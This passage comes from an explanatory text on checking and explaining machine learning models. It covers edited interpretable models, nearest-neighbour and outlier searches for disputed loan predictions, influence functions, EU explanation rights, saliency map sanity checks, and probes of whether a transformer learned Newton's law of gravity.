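| From "yes" to "no" | 52 | 31 (60%) |

The sites that the edited model newly classified as dangerous had spread about half as often as those it newly classified as safe.

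### Site 2639

One of the 109 new errors is site 2639, which is 90 m from the river and experienced shaking of 0.52 g but did not spread. The original model correctly predicted "no", mainly because its pair function for distance and shaking contributed −3.7, although an engineer would expect strong shaking near a river to raise the risk. In the edited model, the same term contributes +3.2, and the model incorrectly predicts "yes". The change in this term alone multiplies the predicted odds of spreading by about 1,000.

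Hsiao and colleagues conclude that the edited model's reasoning deserves more trust even though its answer is wrong. Whether they are right depends on what caused the original pattern. If the pattern was an accident of a few training sites, removing it should not have worsened predictions for other sites.

Chance is a poor explanation for the groundwater pattern. If 21 independent sites each had the overall 42% chance of spreading, two or fewer would spread only about 0.14% of the time. With 35 sites, the probability would be below one in 500,000. Neighbouring sites are not independent, so the real probabilities are higher, but the patterns probably still reflect something about those places.

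If that something is soil type, as Hsiao and colleagues suggest, the original model was right about site 2639 for a reason that is usable in this region, where being close to the river and strongly shaken would indicate soil that resists spreading. The same reasoning could be dangerous elsewhere. In the made-up example, the strongly shaken sites have a recorded risk of 10% because only 10% of them are on sand. In a city where 80% of such sites were on sand, the risk would be 64%, but the model would still predict 10%.

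The original model could also fail in Christchurch itself. Its shaking values come from a single earthquake, and another earthquake could shake different areas hardest. Strong shaking would then no longer indicate the same soil.

The edited model might therefore be better for a future earthquake, but the study can't show this. Its test sites are a random 15% of the same data, so many of them probably lie close to training sites and share their soil. Holding out whole neighbourhoods would be a harder test, and using data from another earthquake would be harder still. On the existing data, the edits raised false alarms from 6.9% to 12.2% of all test sites and only reduced missed cases from 13.2% to 12.8%. Soil samples from the 21 and 35 sites would test the explanation directly. If it is correct, a model that included soil type would probably be better than either the original or the edited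 model.

### Edits tested on a later year

In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) edited a model that finds overshooting tops, which are domes of cloud that strong storms push above their otherwise flat tops. The model, an Explainable Boosting Machine, classified each pixel of a satellite image by its brightness, texture and temperature. They trained it on data from the summers of 2021 and 2022 and ran the final test of their edits on data from the summer of 2024.

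The brightness curve had a strange spike at low values. The researchers found that it came from small, low clouds and other dark areas, not from shadows as they had first suspected, so they flattened it. They also stretched the texture curve and shifted it down, so that strong texture counted for more and weak texture could count against a detection. They did not change the pair functions, including one that gives a high score to dark, cold pixels and helps the model find tops in shadow.

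| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.070 | 0.144 |
| Precision | 0.519 | 0.487 |
| Heidke skill score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.119 | 0.216 |

The edits doubled recall and slightly lowered precision, but this doesn't show that the model's reasoning improved. The original model very rarely predicted "yes", and raising its constant term would also have increased recall. A fair comparison would first adjust the original model to make as many detections as the edited one.

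The labels are also a problem because they mark all strong convection, not just overshooting tops. If 30 of 100 labelled pixels were tops, a perfect detector would appear to miss the other 70. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and give more weight to individual images. In those, the edited model found some likely tops that the original had missed, but it also made some mistakes.

They found that too much fine-tuning made the model worse, so they recommend basing edits on the training data, checking them on separate data only after the first round, and never making a major change because of one image. It also helps to look for a reason behind a strange shape before removing it. In the wind farm study, Bruninx and colleagues expected the controller to cut output more as prices became more negative, but it cut output most sharply between −€150 and −€200 per MWh. In the market data, they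 found that a price in this range was more likely to stay negative until the end of the quarter-hour, possibly because other producers had not yet reacted. Smoothing out the dip would have made the curve look more sensible but could have cost the wind farm money.

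## How does one find similar cases and outliers when a prediction is contested?

A complaint usually concerns one person, but editing a curve affects everyone the model scores. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant an 80% risk of default, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant disputes the figure. Nobody can check the figure directly, because without the loan the applicant can't repay or default. The bank can only look at what happened to similar people, which takes three searches.

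| Search | What it finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | Past cases with nearly the same features | 20 past borrowers with a similar income, debt and age |
| Exceptions | Similar cases with a different prediction or outcome | A borrower who earned €2,000 more and got a prediction of 27% |
| Position of the contested case | Whether the case lies outside the data | No past borrower had so much debt on so low an income |

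The last search is easy to forget because a program set to return the 20 nearest cases always returns 20, even if none of them resembles the applicant.

### What "similar" can mean

Which past case counts as most similar depends heavily on how similarity is measured, as a made-up additive model shows. The model starts from a log-odds score of −1.0 and adds 0.8 for an income below €25,000, 1.3 for a debt above €12,000, and 0.3 for an age under 30 or over 65. An applicant who earns €24,000, owes €13,000 and is 28 therefore scores 1.4, which is a risk of 80%. Any of three past borrowers could count as the most similar case.

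| Borrower | Income | Debt | Age | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €26,000 | €11,000 | 31 | 27% |
| B | €15,000 | €25,000 | 27 | 80% |
| C | €23,000 | €14,000 | 68 | 80% |

The first three rows below give the straight-line distance from the applicant, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. The last row counts shared leaves, the end points of the model's trees, if the model has one tree per feature, with separate leaves for people under 30 and over 65.

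| Measure | A | B | C | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 2,828 | 15,000 | 1,415 | C |
| Scaled features | 0.54 | 2.57 | 4.01 | A |
| Attributions | 1.56 | 0 | 0 | B and C |
| Shared leaves | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | B |

In raw numbers, a difference of 40 years counts the same as a difference of €40, so age hardly affects which cases are neighbours. Scaling corrects this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation (here €10,000, €5,000 and 10 years). Scaled features are a sensible starting point because they don't depend on the model, so a faulty model can't distort the choice of neighbours. But they give every feature equal weight, including features unrelated to default. A specialist can set better weights, preferably before seeing any neighbours, because anyone who sets them afterwards can pick the neighbours that suit their side.

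Comparing attributions or leaves shows whether the model treats two cases alike. This helps explain a prediction, because a simple random forest predicts a weighted average of the outcomes of training cases that share leaves with the new one. But the comparison is partly circular as a check on the model. If the model is wrong to treat debts of €13,000 and €25,000 the same way, the same mistake makes borrower B look identical to the applicant.

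For images, distances between raw pixel values mean little, because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change most of the values. Analysts instead compare the numbers that a network computes in one of its inner layers. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) found in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that later layers generally worked better for their neighbour-based score. The check is still circular, because the network being checked determines which images count as similar. A network that recognises horses by a photographer's copyright tag would probably place tagged photographs close together, whatever they show.

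Every kind of distance becomes less useful as the number of features grows. If features were independent and evenly spread, a box drawn around a case to hold 1% of the data would cover 10% of each feature's range with two features, 63% with ten, and 90% with the 46 features of the pneumonia model. Patients in that last box could differ widely from one another. Real features are correlated, so the problem is usually milder.

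### Exceptions among the neighbours

Borrower A closely resembles the applicant, but A's predicted risk is 27% and the applicant's is 80% because they are on opposite sides of three of the model's thresholds: €25,000 for income, €12,000 for debt and 30 for age. The analyst can replace the applicant's values with A's one at a time to see which threshold matters most. Using A's age lowers the applicant's predicted risk to 75%, using A's income lowers it to 65%, and using A's debt lowers it to 52%. This is similar to a counterfactual explanation, except that it compares the applicant with a real person whose outcome the bank knows.

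The comparison also suggests a way to test whether a debt of €12,000 marks such a sharp rise in risk. If it does, borrowers who owed slightly more should have defaulted much more often than otherwise similar borrowers who owed slightly less. The equivalent test for site 2639 in Christchurch would be whether other strongly shaken sites near the river also did not spread.

Exceptions can also differ in outcome. If 4 of 20 similar borrowers defaulted, the bank could read their files for something that the other 16 lack, such as a recent job loss that the data don't record. With so few cases, it will nearly always find something. Among 30 irrelevant yes-or-no facts, each true of half of all borrowers, about four would be the same for all four defaulters by chance. The bank would need to test anything it finds this way on other borrowers.

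Nobody wants to read 500 files. In 2016, Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo proposed summarising a large set of cases with prototypes and criticisms. Prototypes are a few real cases that together resemble the whole set, and criticisms are real cases that the prototypes represent badly. To find the criticisms, their method calculates

w(c) = (1/n) Σi k(xi, c) − (1/m) Σj k(pj, c)

Here xi are the n cases, pj are the m prototypes, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 with distance. The method selects cases where w is far from zero. A large positive value means that many cases but few prototypes lie near c. If 450 of the 500 neighbours and all the prototypes are employees, a self-employed borrower is a likely criticism. For a self-employed applicant, that borrower's file could be more informative than all the prototypes. The result depends on k,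 so the earlier questions about similarity apply too.

### Is the contested case itself an outlier?

The simplest way to measure whether an applicant is an outlier is the distance to the k-th nearest training case. To judge whether that distance is large, the bank can compare it with the same distance for past borrowers whom it kept out of training. If the tenth-nearest case is within 1.2 standard deviations for 99% of those borrowers, but 3.1 away for the applicant, the model had very few similar cases to learn from.

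Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, takes correlations into account:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where μ is the average case and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose income and rent have a correlation of 0.9. One applicant is two standard deviations above average on both. Another has the same high income, but a rent two standard deviations below average. Both are 2.8 from the average in scaled features, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of applicants have a distance below about 2.4, so only the combination of high income and low rent stands out.

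This works well if the data form a single cluster, but it fails for a bank whose customers are mostly students and pensioners. Their average age might be 45, so a 45-year-old would look typical even though the bank has almost no customers of that age.

The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and colleagues proposed in 2000, compares a case with its own surroundings:

LOF(x) = average density around the neighbours of x / density around x

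Density here is roughly one divided by the average distance to the k nearest cases, though the full definition smooths out very short distances. Suppose the bank's employed borrowers lie about 0.1 apart and its farmers about 1.0 apart. One applicant is 0.8 from the nearest employees, and another, a farmer, is 1.0 from the nearest other farmers. The farmer is more unusual by plain distance, but is only as isolated as other farmers and so has a local outlier factor of about 1. The first applicant's factor is about 8.

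That makes it good at finding records that don't belong where they are, such as typing errors. For a contested prediction, the plain distance is often more relevant, because the model had few similar farmers to learn from, even if this one is normal among them.

A model can still predict an outlier correctly, and a case that looks ordinary can be exceptional in a way the data don't record. For example, an applicant who lost their job yesterday has the same recorded features as the day before.

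### Trust scores

Jiang and colleagues combine the search for neighbours with the model's own verdict. Their trust score takes four steps:

1. Within each class, such as "defaulted" and "repaid", find the distance from every training case to its k-th nearest neighbour, and discard the cases with the largest distances.
2. Measure how far the new case is from the nearest remaining case of the predicted class.
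3. Measure how far it is from the nearest remaining case of any other class.
4. Divide the distance from step 3 by the distance from step 2.

If the model predicts default, and the nearest defaulter is 0.6 away and the nearest borrower who repaid is 0.2 away, the trust score is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A score below 1 is a warning that the case looks more like another class than the predicted one.

In experiments, the trust score identified correct predictions better than the model's own confidence did when there were few or moderately many features. It did less well with many features. Jiang and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, that a low score means the model probably disagrees with the best possible classifier for those features. Even that classifier can be wrong about an individual case, so a prediction the score flags as unreasonable may still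 be correct.

The score is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how far away the neighbours are. If an applicant is 10 standard deviations from the nearest defaulter and 30 from the nearest borrower who repaid, a prediction of default gets a score of 3. That seems to support the prediction, even though the training data contains no one similar to the applicant.

A low score also doesn't always count against a refusal. If the bank refuses everyone with a risk above 15%, it can reasonably refuse people whose neighbours mostly repaid.

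*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) extends the idea with a second model that adjusts the classifier's output using information about the neighbours. The size of the adjustment depends partly on how tightly the neighbours are packed around the case.

### Four defaults among twenty neighbours

Suppose the bank finds the 20 past borrowers who are nearest to the applicant in scaled features, and 4 of them defaulted. Their default rate is 20%, but 20 people are a small sample. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate:

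[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.2, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 8% to 42%. It excludes 80%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the neighbours' record and the prediction. But this doesn't make the applicant's risk 20%, because the applicant may differ from the neighbours in a way that affects risk. To find out, the bank should check the model's predictions for the same 20 people.

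| Average prediction for the 20 | Defaults expected | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | The model overestimates the risk of this whole group |
| 22% | 4.4 | The model is about right for the neighbours but separates the applicant from them |

The applicant in the first row has a strong case. If each of the 20 borrowers really had an 80% risk of default, independently of the others, the chance of four or fewer defaults would be less than one in ten million. The predictions should come from a model that wasn't trained on these borrowers, since a model that has memorised their outcomes will appear to be right about them.

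In the second row, the dispute is about how the applicant differs from the neighbours. If most of the neighbours resemble borrower A, just on the safer side of the model's thresholds, the bank has to test the thresholds on a larger group. But the difference could also justify a high prediction. If the applicant missed three loan payments last month and none of the neighbours did, 80% might be right.

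The default rate also depends on how many neighbours are counted. For example, 3 of the nearest 5 might have defaulted, 4 of the nearest 20 and 15 of the nearest 100. The applicant would prefer to quote the 15% rate, while the bank would prefer 60%. Larger groups give narrower intervals but include people who are less similar to the applicant, so the written plan should state the number of neighbours, and reporting the results for a few other group sizes is useful.

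The 20% means much less if even the nearest borrowers are far away. Suppose the twentieth neighbour is usually within half a standard deviation, but the applicant's nearest neighbour is three standard deviations away. The 20 borrowers are then only less distant than the rest, so their record is weak evidence against the prediction. The prediction has little support either, because the model had no closer cases to learn from. Someone would have to decide on other evidence, such as the applicant's bank statements.

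Earlier decisions can also have changed the neighbours' outcomes. Suppose the loan officers remember which of the 20 had guarantors.

| | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a guarantor | 15 | 1 | 7% | 1% to 30% |
| Without a guarantor | 5 | 3 | 60% | 23% to 88% |

The same 20 files are compatible with a risk of 80% for an applicant without a guarantor. The asthmatic patients with pneumonia pose the same problem, because their good outcomes are weak evidence of how a similar patient would do if the hospital sent that patient home.

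The records don't include people the bank refused. If loan officers turned down 30 similar applicants because something about them seemed worrying, the 20 who got loans are probably safer than the group as a whole.

### Which training cases pushed the prediction?

The most similar cases are not always the ones that produced the prediction. A few mislabelled borrowers could account for much of the 80%, and removing one borrower who has hundreds of near-duplicates in the data would barely change it. Influence methods estimate how a prediction would change if a particular training case were missing. Removing the case and retraining the model measures this directly, but requires a separate retraining for each case.

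The influence function avoids retraining. It comes from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

Here z is the training case, z′ is the contested case with a particular answer attached, such as "default", L is the loss, the error that training minimises, and θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. The rightmost term, ∇L(θ, z), describes how the loss on the training case changes as the parameters change. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the parameters, and its inverse converts ∇L(θ, z) into a shift in the parameters. The term for z′ converts this shift into a change in loss on the contested case. A positive value means that removing z would make the model fit that answer less well. Dividing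 by the number of training cases gives the estimated size of the change.

A model with a single parameter shows how the approximation works. Four houses sold for 100 thousand euros each and a fifth for 200 thousand, and the model predicts their average, 120. Without the expensive house it would predict 100, a change of −20. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for that house is 120 − 200 = −80 and H is 1, so the estimated change in the parameter is −80/5 = −16. The estimate falls short of −20 because the method measures the effect of a tiny reduction in the house's weight and extrapolates to complete removal. With thousands of houses, the difference would be negligible.

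Large networks have far too many parameters for anyone to calculate H⁻¹ exactly, so researchers have developed cheaper methods. TracIn, by Garima Pruthi and colleagues (2020), leaves out H and adds up the effects of training as it happened:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σt ηt ∇L(θt, z) · ∇L(θt, z′)

The sum runs over copies of the model saved during training, and ηt is the learning rate when each copy was saved. A large positive value means that training steps that improved the fit to z also improved the fit to z′. TRAK, by Sung Min Park and colleagues (2023), compresses the gradients with random projections, treats the network as a linear model of the compressed gradients, and averages the results over several trained networks.

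### Influence on deep networks

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that the derivation also typically assumes this minimum is the only one. Neural networks usually satisfy neither assumption. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) also cites evidence that the estimates change with the training settings and the method used to approximate H.

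Even exact retraining can give an unclear result. Suppose the applicant's predicted risk has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across random seeds, and removing one borrower lowers it by 0.1 points on average. The bank would need about 7,200 retrainings with the borrower and another 7,200 without to distinguish that effect from noise. Removing one case at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If two borrowers have identical records, removing either one changes the prediction little, but removing both might change it a lot.

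Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential examples are related to the behaviour they are said to explain. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each property, such as the use of "himself" and "herself" or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they trained one model on all the texts and another without the texts that contained the property. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it from the removed texts, so a good influence method should find those texts.

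On average, the high-influence examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property itself. The number of relevant examples, and the way they were relevant, varied with the property, the size of the model and the approximation. Checking whether the examples contain the property is a more demanding test than judging whether the top ones seem plausible, because a text can score highly for a feature that tends to occur alongside the right one.

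Earlier attempts to find the texts that state a fact also had mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work in which an influence method did this worse than an ordinary keyword search. In another study, the supporting documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Researchers disagree about what influence captures. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) argues that it reflects shared internal mechanisms as well as surface similarity. The paper cites a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues in which influence tracked shared steps of reasoning. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that surface features drive the signal. The two readings may be compatible, since Grosse and colleagues found more abstract connections in larger models.

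Two recent methods are designed to avoid the faulty assumptions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) samples many slightly different versions of the trained network and measures whether the losses on two cases rise and fall together, so it doesn't need the inverse of H. The paper reports that this matches the best classical methods and handles large models better. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) studies MAGIC, a method that fixes the random starting point and the order of the data, then calculates how each example affected that one training run. This suits a dispute about a particular model better than an average over models that nobody used. But MAGIC requires a smooth training procedure, and the paper finds that the validity of its results depends on the training recipe, so a developer can't count on applying it to a finished model years later.

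Tabular models are often small enough for the bank to skip these approximations and retrain the model instead. The bank can remove a whole suspicious group, such as all the records from one branch, retrain with 20 random seeds, and compare the applicant's average predicted risk with and without the group. If the risk falls from 80% to 35% without the group, the bank knows that the high prediction came from those records. It still has to check the original files to find out whether the records are wrong.

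### Nearest neighbours in court

Courts have a similar problem with machine evidence, because a system's overall accuracy is little help in judging one defendant's case. In *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors* (Penn State Law Review, 2020), Lau and Biedermann compare this with an appeal, where the court reads the lower court's reasoning and would never decide the case from that court's reversal rate. They are also sceptical about a system's own confidence. IBM's Watson once answered "Toronto" to a quiz question about US cities with a confidence of about 30%, a number that means little to anyone outside the system.

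One article proposes that judges and lawyers ask for the training cases nearest to the one in dispute, much as they already look for precedents. A judge given a prediction that a convict will reoffend could then see how similar people were classified and what they did. The article also applies the idea to the search for relevant documents in civil cases and to forensic comparisons such as fingerprints. The method requires access to the training records but not to the system's source code, though a company might be just as reluctant to disclose the records.

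Lau and Biedermann present the analysis as additional information and say that it is neither perfect nor a complete test. They also call distance an extremely complicated subject, and their introductory example shows why. They compare three arrows with coordinates [8, 1], [6, 2] and [2, 8]. After each is divided by its length, the first is 0.20 from the second and 1.13 from the third. This measure treats [8, 1] and [80, 10] as identical. That is often sensible for documents, where length matters less than content, but it would equate a person with 8 arrests and 1 conviction with a person with 80 arrests and 10 convictions. A lawyer who asks for the nearest neighbours should therefore ask how the other side measured distance.

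The outcomes need the same scrutiny as the bank's, because someone in prison has little opportunity to reoffend and arrest records partly reflect where the police were looking.

*Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), part of the 2025 edition of the US *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for judges, lists questions that judges should be able to answer. They include whether the developers designed the model for this use, whether the person deciding the facts understands its limitations and biases, whether the output is relevant and reliable, and, if an algorithm made any part of a judicial decision, whether the record allows an appeal. These are useful grounds for an objection, but the guide gives no legal judgments about particular applications.

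### Rights to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions made using AI. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover critical infrastructure systems, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

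According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and legislators did not postpone Article 86. The rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, however, don't apply until 2 December 2027. On this wording, people have had the right in Article 86 since August 2026, but it is uncertain how they can enforce it before the classification rules take effect.

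The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 doesn't specify how detailed they must be.

The EU Court of Justice was more specific in February 2025, in a case on EU data protection law (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complicated formula would not be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

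A customer who is told "you would have got the contract with €3,000 less debt" learns how the model treats her, but not whether people like her actually fail to pay. To find that out, she would need the outcomes of similar customers, which neither Article 86 nor the judgment expressly requires a company to provide. Privacy limits what the company could disclose about other customers, though a count such as "4 of the 20 most similar customers failed to pay" would rarely identify anyone.

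## How are neural networks and language models checked?

A bank can test whether €3,000 less debt would change a decision, because debt is a column in its table and means the same thing for every applicant. Images have no such columns. A network receives a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, and a number that describes lung in one chest X-ray may describe collarbone in the next. Words have meanings, but these depend on the surrounding words. "Pneumonia" in a doctor's note suggests the disease, unless the note says "no sign of pneumonia".

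Specialists have expectations about concepts such as collapsed lungs and negation, but a network processes numbers such as pixel values. An analyst therefore has to connect the numbers to the concepts first, either in the input (by marking or erasing part of an image) or inside the network (by finding internal values that track a concept). This step can go wrong even if the rest of the check is sound, so it needs its own controls.

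### Saliency maps and randomised networks

A saliency map shows each pixel's attribution as a colour. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

Mi = |∂s/∂xi|

Here, s is the network's score for a class such as "dog", and xi is the value of pixel i. LIME and KernelSHAP (the general-purpose version of SHAP) usually divide the image into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and hide whole patches at a time.

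People often judged these methods by how convincing the maps looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that this can be misleading. They proposed two tests:

1. Replace the network's weights with random numbers and draw the map again.
2. Shuffle the training labels, retrain the network and draw the map again.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model and its training data. A network with random weights has not learned anything about dogs, so if its saliency map still outlines the dog in an image, the outline must come from the image. Some of the methods they tested produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the training data. They compare this to edge detection, which finds outlines without any training, and conclude that such methods are unsuitable for debugging a model.

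According to the results collected in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients pass both tests, while Guided Backpropagation, which produces particularly crisp pictures, fails both. Results for Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a network's later layers, depend on the variant. The collection includes no results for LIME or KernelSHAP.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) fills that gap with 565 test images. It measures whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order and whether they contain similar edges. After the weights of two networks were randomised, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the pixels very differently, but the edges still had a correlation of about 0.86. The superpixels come from the image, so their outlines stay the same when the weights change. On a third network, the similarity was 0, but only because the randomised network no longer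 responded to the superpixels, which left the maps blank. The result of the test therefore depends on the measure and on the network.

Passing the test is also weak evidence. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would produce new noise. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) says the test has important shortcomings and uses it only alongside others.

### Highlighted regions and expert annotations

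Another check compares the attribution map with a region an expert marked. If a radiologist's outline contains K pixels, the analyst can take the K pixels with the highest attributions and calculate the percentage that lie inside the outline. When the outline covers 2% of the image, a random map scores about 2%.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares explanation maps with marked image regions for several networks, partly on X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Larger networks didn't consistently produce maps that agreed better with the marked regions.

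A map can also highlight the same area as the radiologist when the model is using the wrong feature. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that a model for detecting pneumothorax had an AUC of 0.94 when the positive cases had a drain and 0.77 when they did not. A drain sits in the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung, so a map that highlights that area doesn't show which of the two the model uses. Erasing the drain from the image and rerunning the model would be a better test.

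Poor agreement is also ambiguous, because the map may be unfaithful or the model may use a genuine sign outside the outline, such as a windpipe that the trapped air has pushed to one side.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers had often taken the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another, so any difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering, predicted the label.

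The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but fell to about 0.70 on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers also trained a second type of network to turn negative images into positive-looking ones, and it changed some of the same details.

The fall in AUC alone wouldn't have identified the cause, since patients at the other hospitals might have been harder to diagnose. The maps alone would also have been weak evidence, but they suggested a specific cause, which an analyst can test by swapping the letters between two images and seeing whether the predictions change.

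### Tests with human-defined concepts

Concept tests start from something a specialist can name. In the best-known one, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, an analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter for the class "zebra" collects striped pictures and random pictures, and runs both through the network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups by the values in an inner layer. The direction from the random group towards the striped group is a vector v, and the sensitivity of a picture x to stripes is

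S(x) = ∇h s(x) · v

where h stands for the values in the inner layer and s is the score for "zebra". The test result is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If it is 95%, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 95 pictures out of 100.

A meaningless direction can also score 95%, because the gradients for pictures of one class often point in similar directions. The analyst repeats the test with random pictures in place of the striped ones and checks whether the striped pictures give a clearly different score. The striped pictures should also have little in common besides stripes. If most of them show animals on grass, the direction may partly represent grass.

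A program can also search for concepts by itself. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) ran its own search method on a trained network and on one with random weights, and found very different concepts for "chain saw" in the two. This shows that the concepts depend on training, but not that they match anything a specialist would name.

Many studies test only whether a concept can be read from a network's internal values, which is an easier question. They usually use a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict the concept from those values. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) shows that this can badly mislead. It applied probes to the internal values of a drug-design network for 32,054 molecules. The probes accounted for 99.6% of the variation in molecular size and 59% of the variation in a standard score of drug-likeness. The classification probes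 fell to chance level when the labels were shuffled, so the results weren't due to memorisation.

They then built the same network without training it. Its values predicted drug-likeness almost as well as the trained network's (R² of 0.581, against 0.586) and predicted size slightly better. The probes had detected information already in the molecule's description, which any network of this design would pass along. Training did change the network, since only the trained one can design good molecules, but the probes didn't detect that change.

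### A network that predicts orbits

Physics offers a cleaner test of whether a network has learned a known regularity, because the law is known exactly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol.

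The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet would stay where it was.

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity,

F = G m1m2/r²

where m1 is the mass of the planet, m2 the mass of the star and r the distance between them. Their test was fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further on a new task. A network that already represents the law should need only a few examples to predict forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

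Next they fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force, using about 9,000 simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, to five samples of 1,000 predictions for other systems.

| Sample | Recovered formula for F (up to a constant factor) | Includes distance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m2) | Yes |
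| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m1)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) | No |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) | No |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't include distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that averages the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law from that program's predictions all five times.

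They conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five samples were drawn at random from the same test cases, and the same fine-tuned network made the predictions. If the predictions follow no short formula, the search may fit the noise in each sample and so return a different formula each time. The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network contains five laws of its own.

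A planet's orbit also reveals almost nothing about its own mass, m1, because its acceleration, Gm2/r², doesn't depend on m1. Yet the force is proportional to m1, which varied by a factor of up to 10,000 between planets. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. For our own solar system, they also rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the effect of mass, but the predictions were still poor. Another network, trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, gave an incorrect law, F ∝ m1/e^r. The unknown masses therefore can't fully explain the failure.

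### Did the network learn no law at all?

One objection is that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its internal values. They tested on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
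|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making a network appear to have already learned something it hadn't. In a simulation of exploding stars, where the network's own predictions were bad, the probe found almost nothing, but fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.71, apparently because it taught the network the answer during the test.

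Internò and colleagues blame the loss of knowledge on narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That fits the test on our own solar system, but for the test that produced the formulas, Vafa and colleagues describe drawing star masses between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's.

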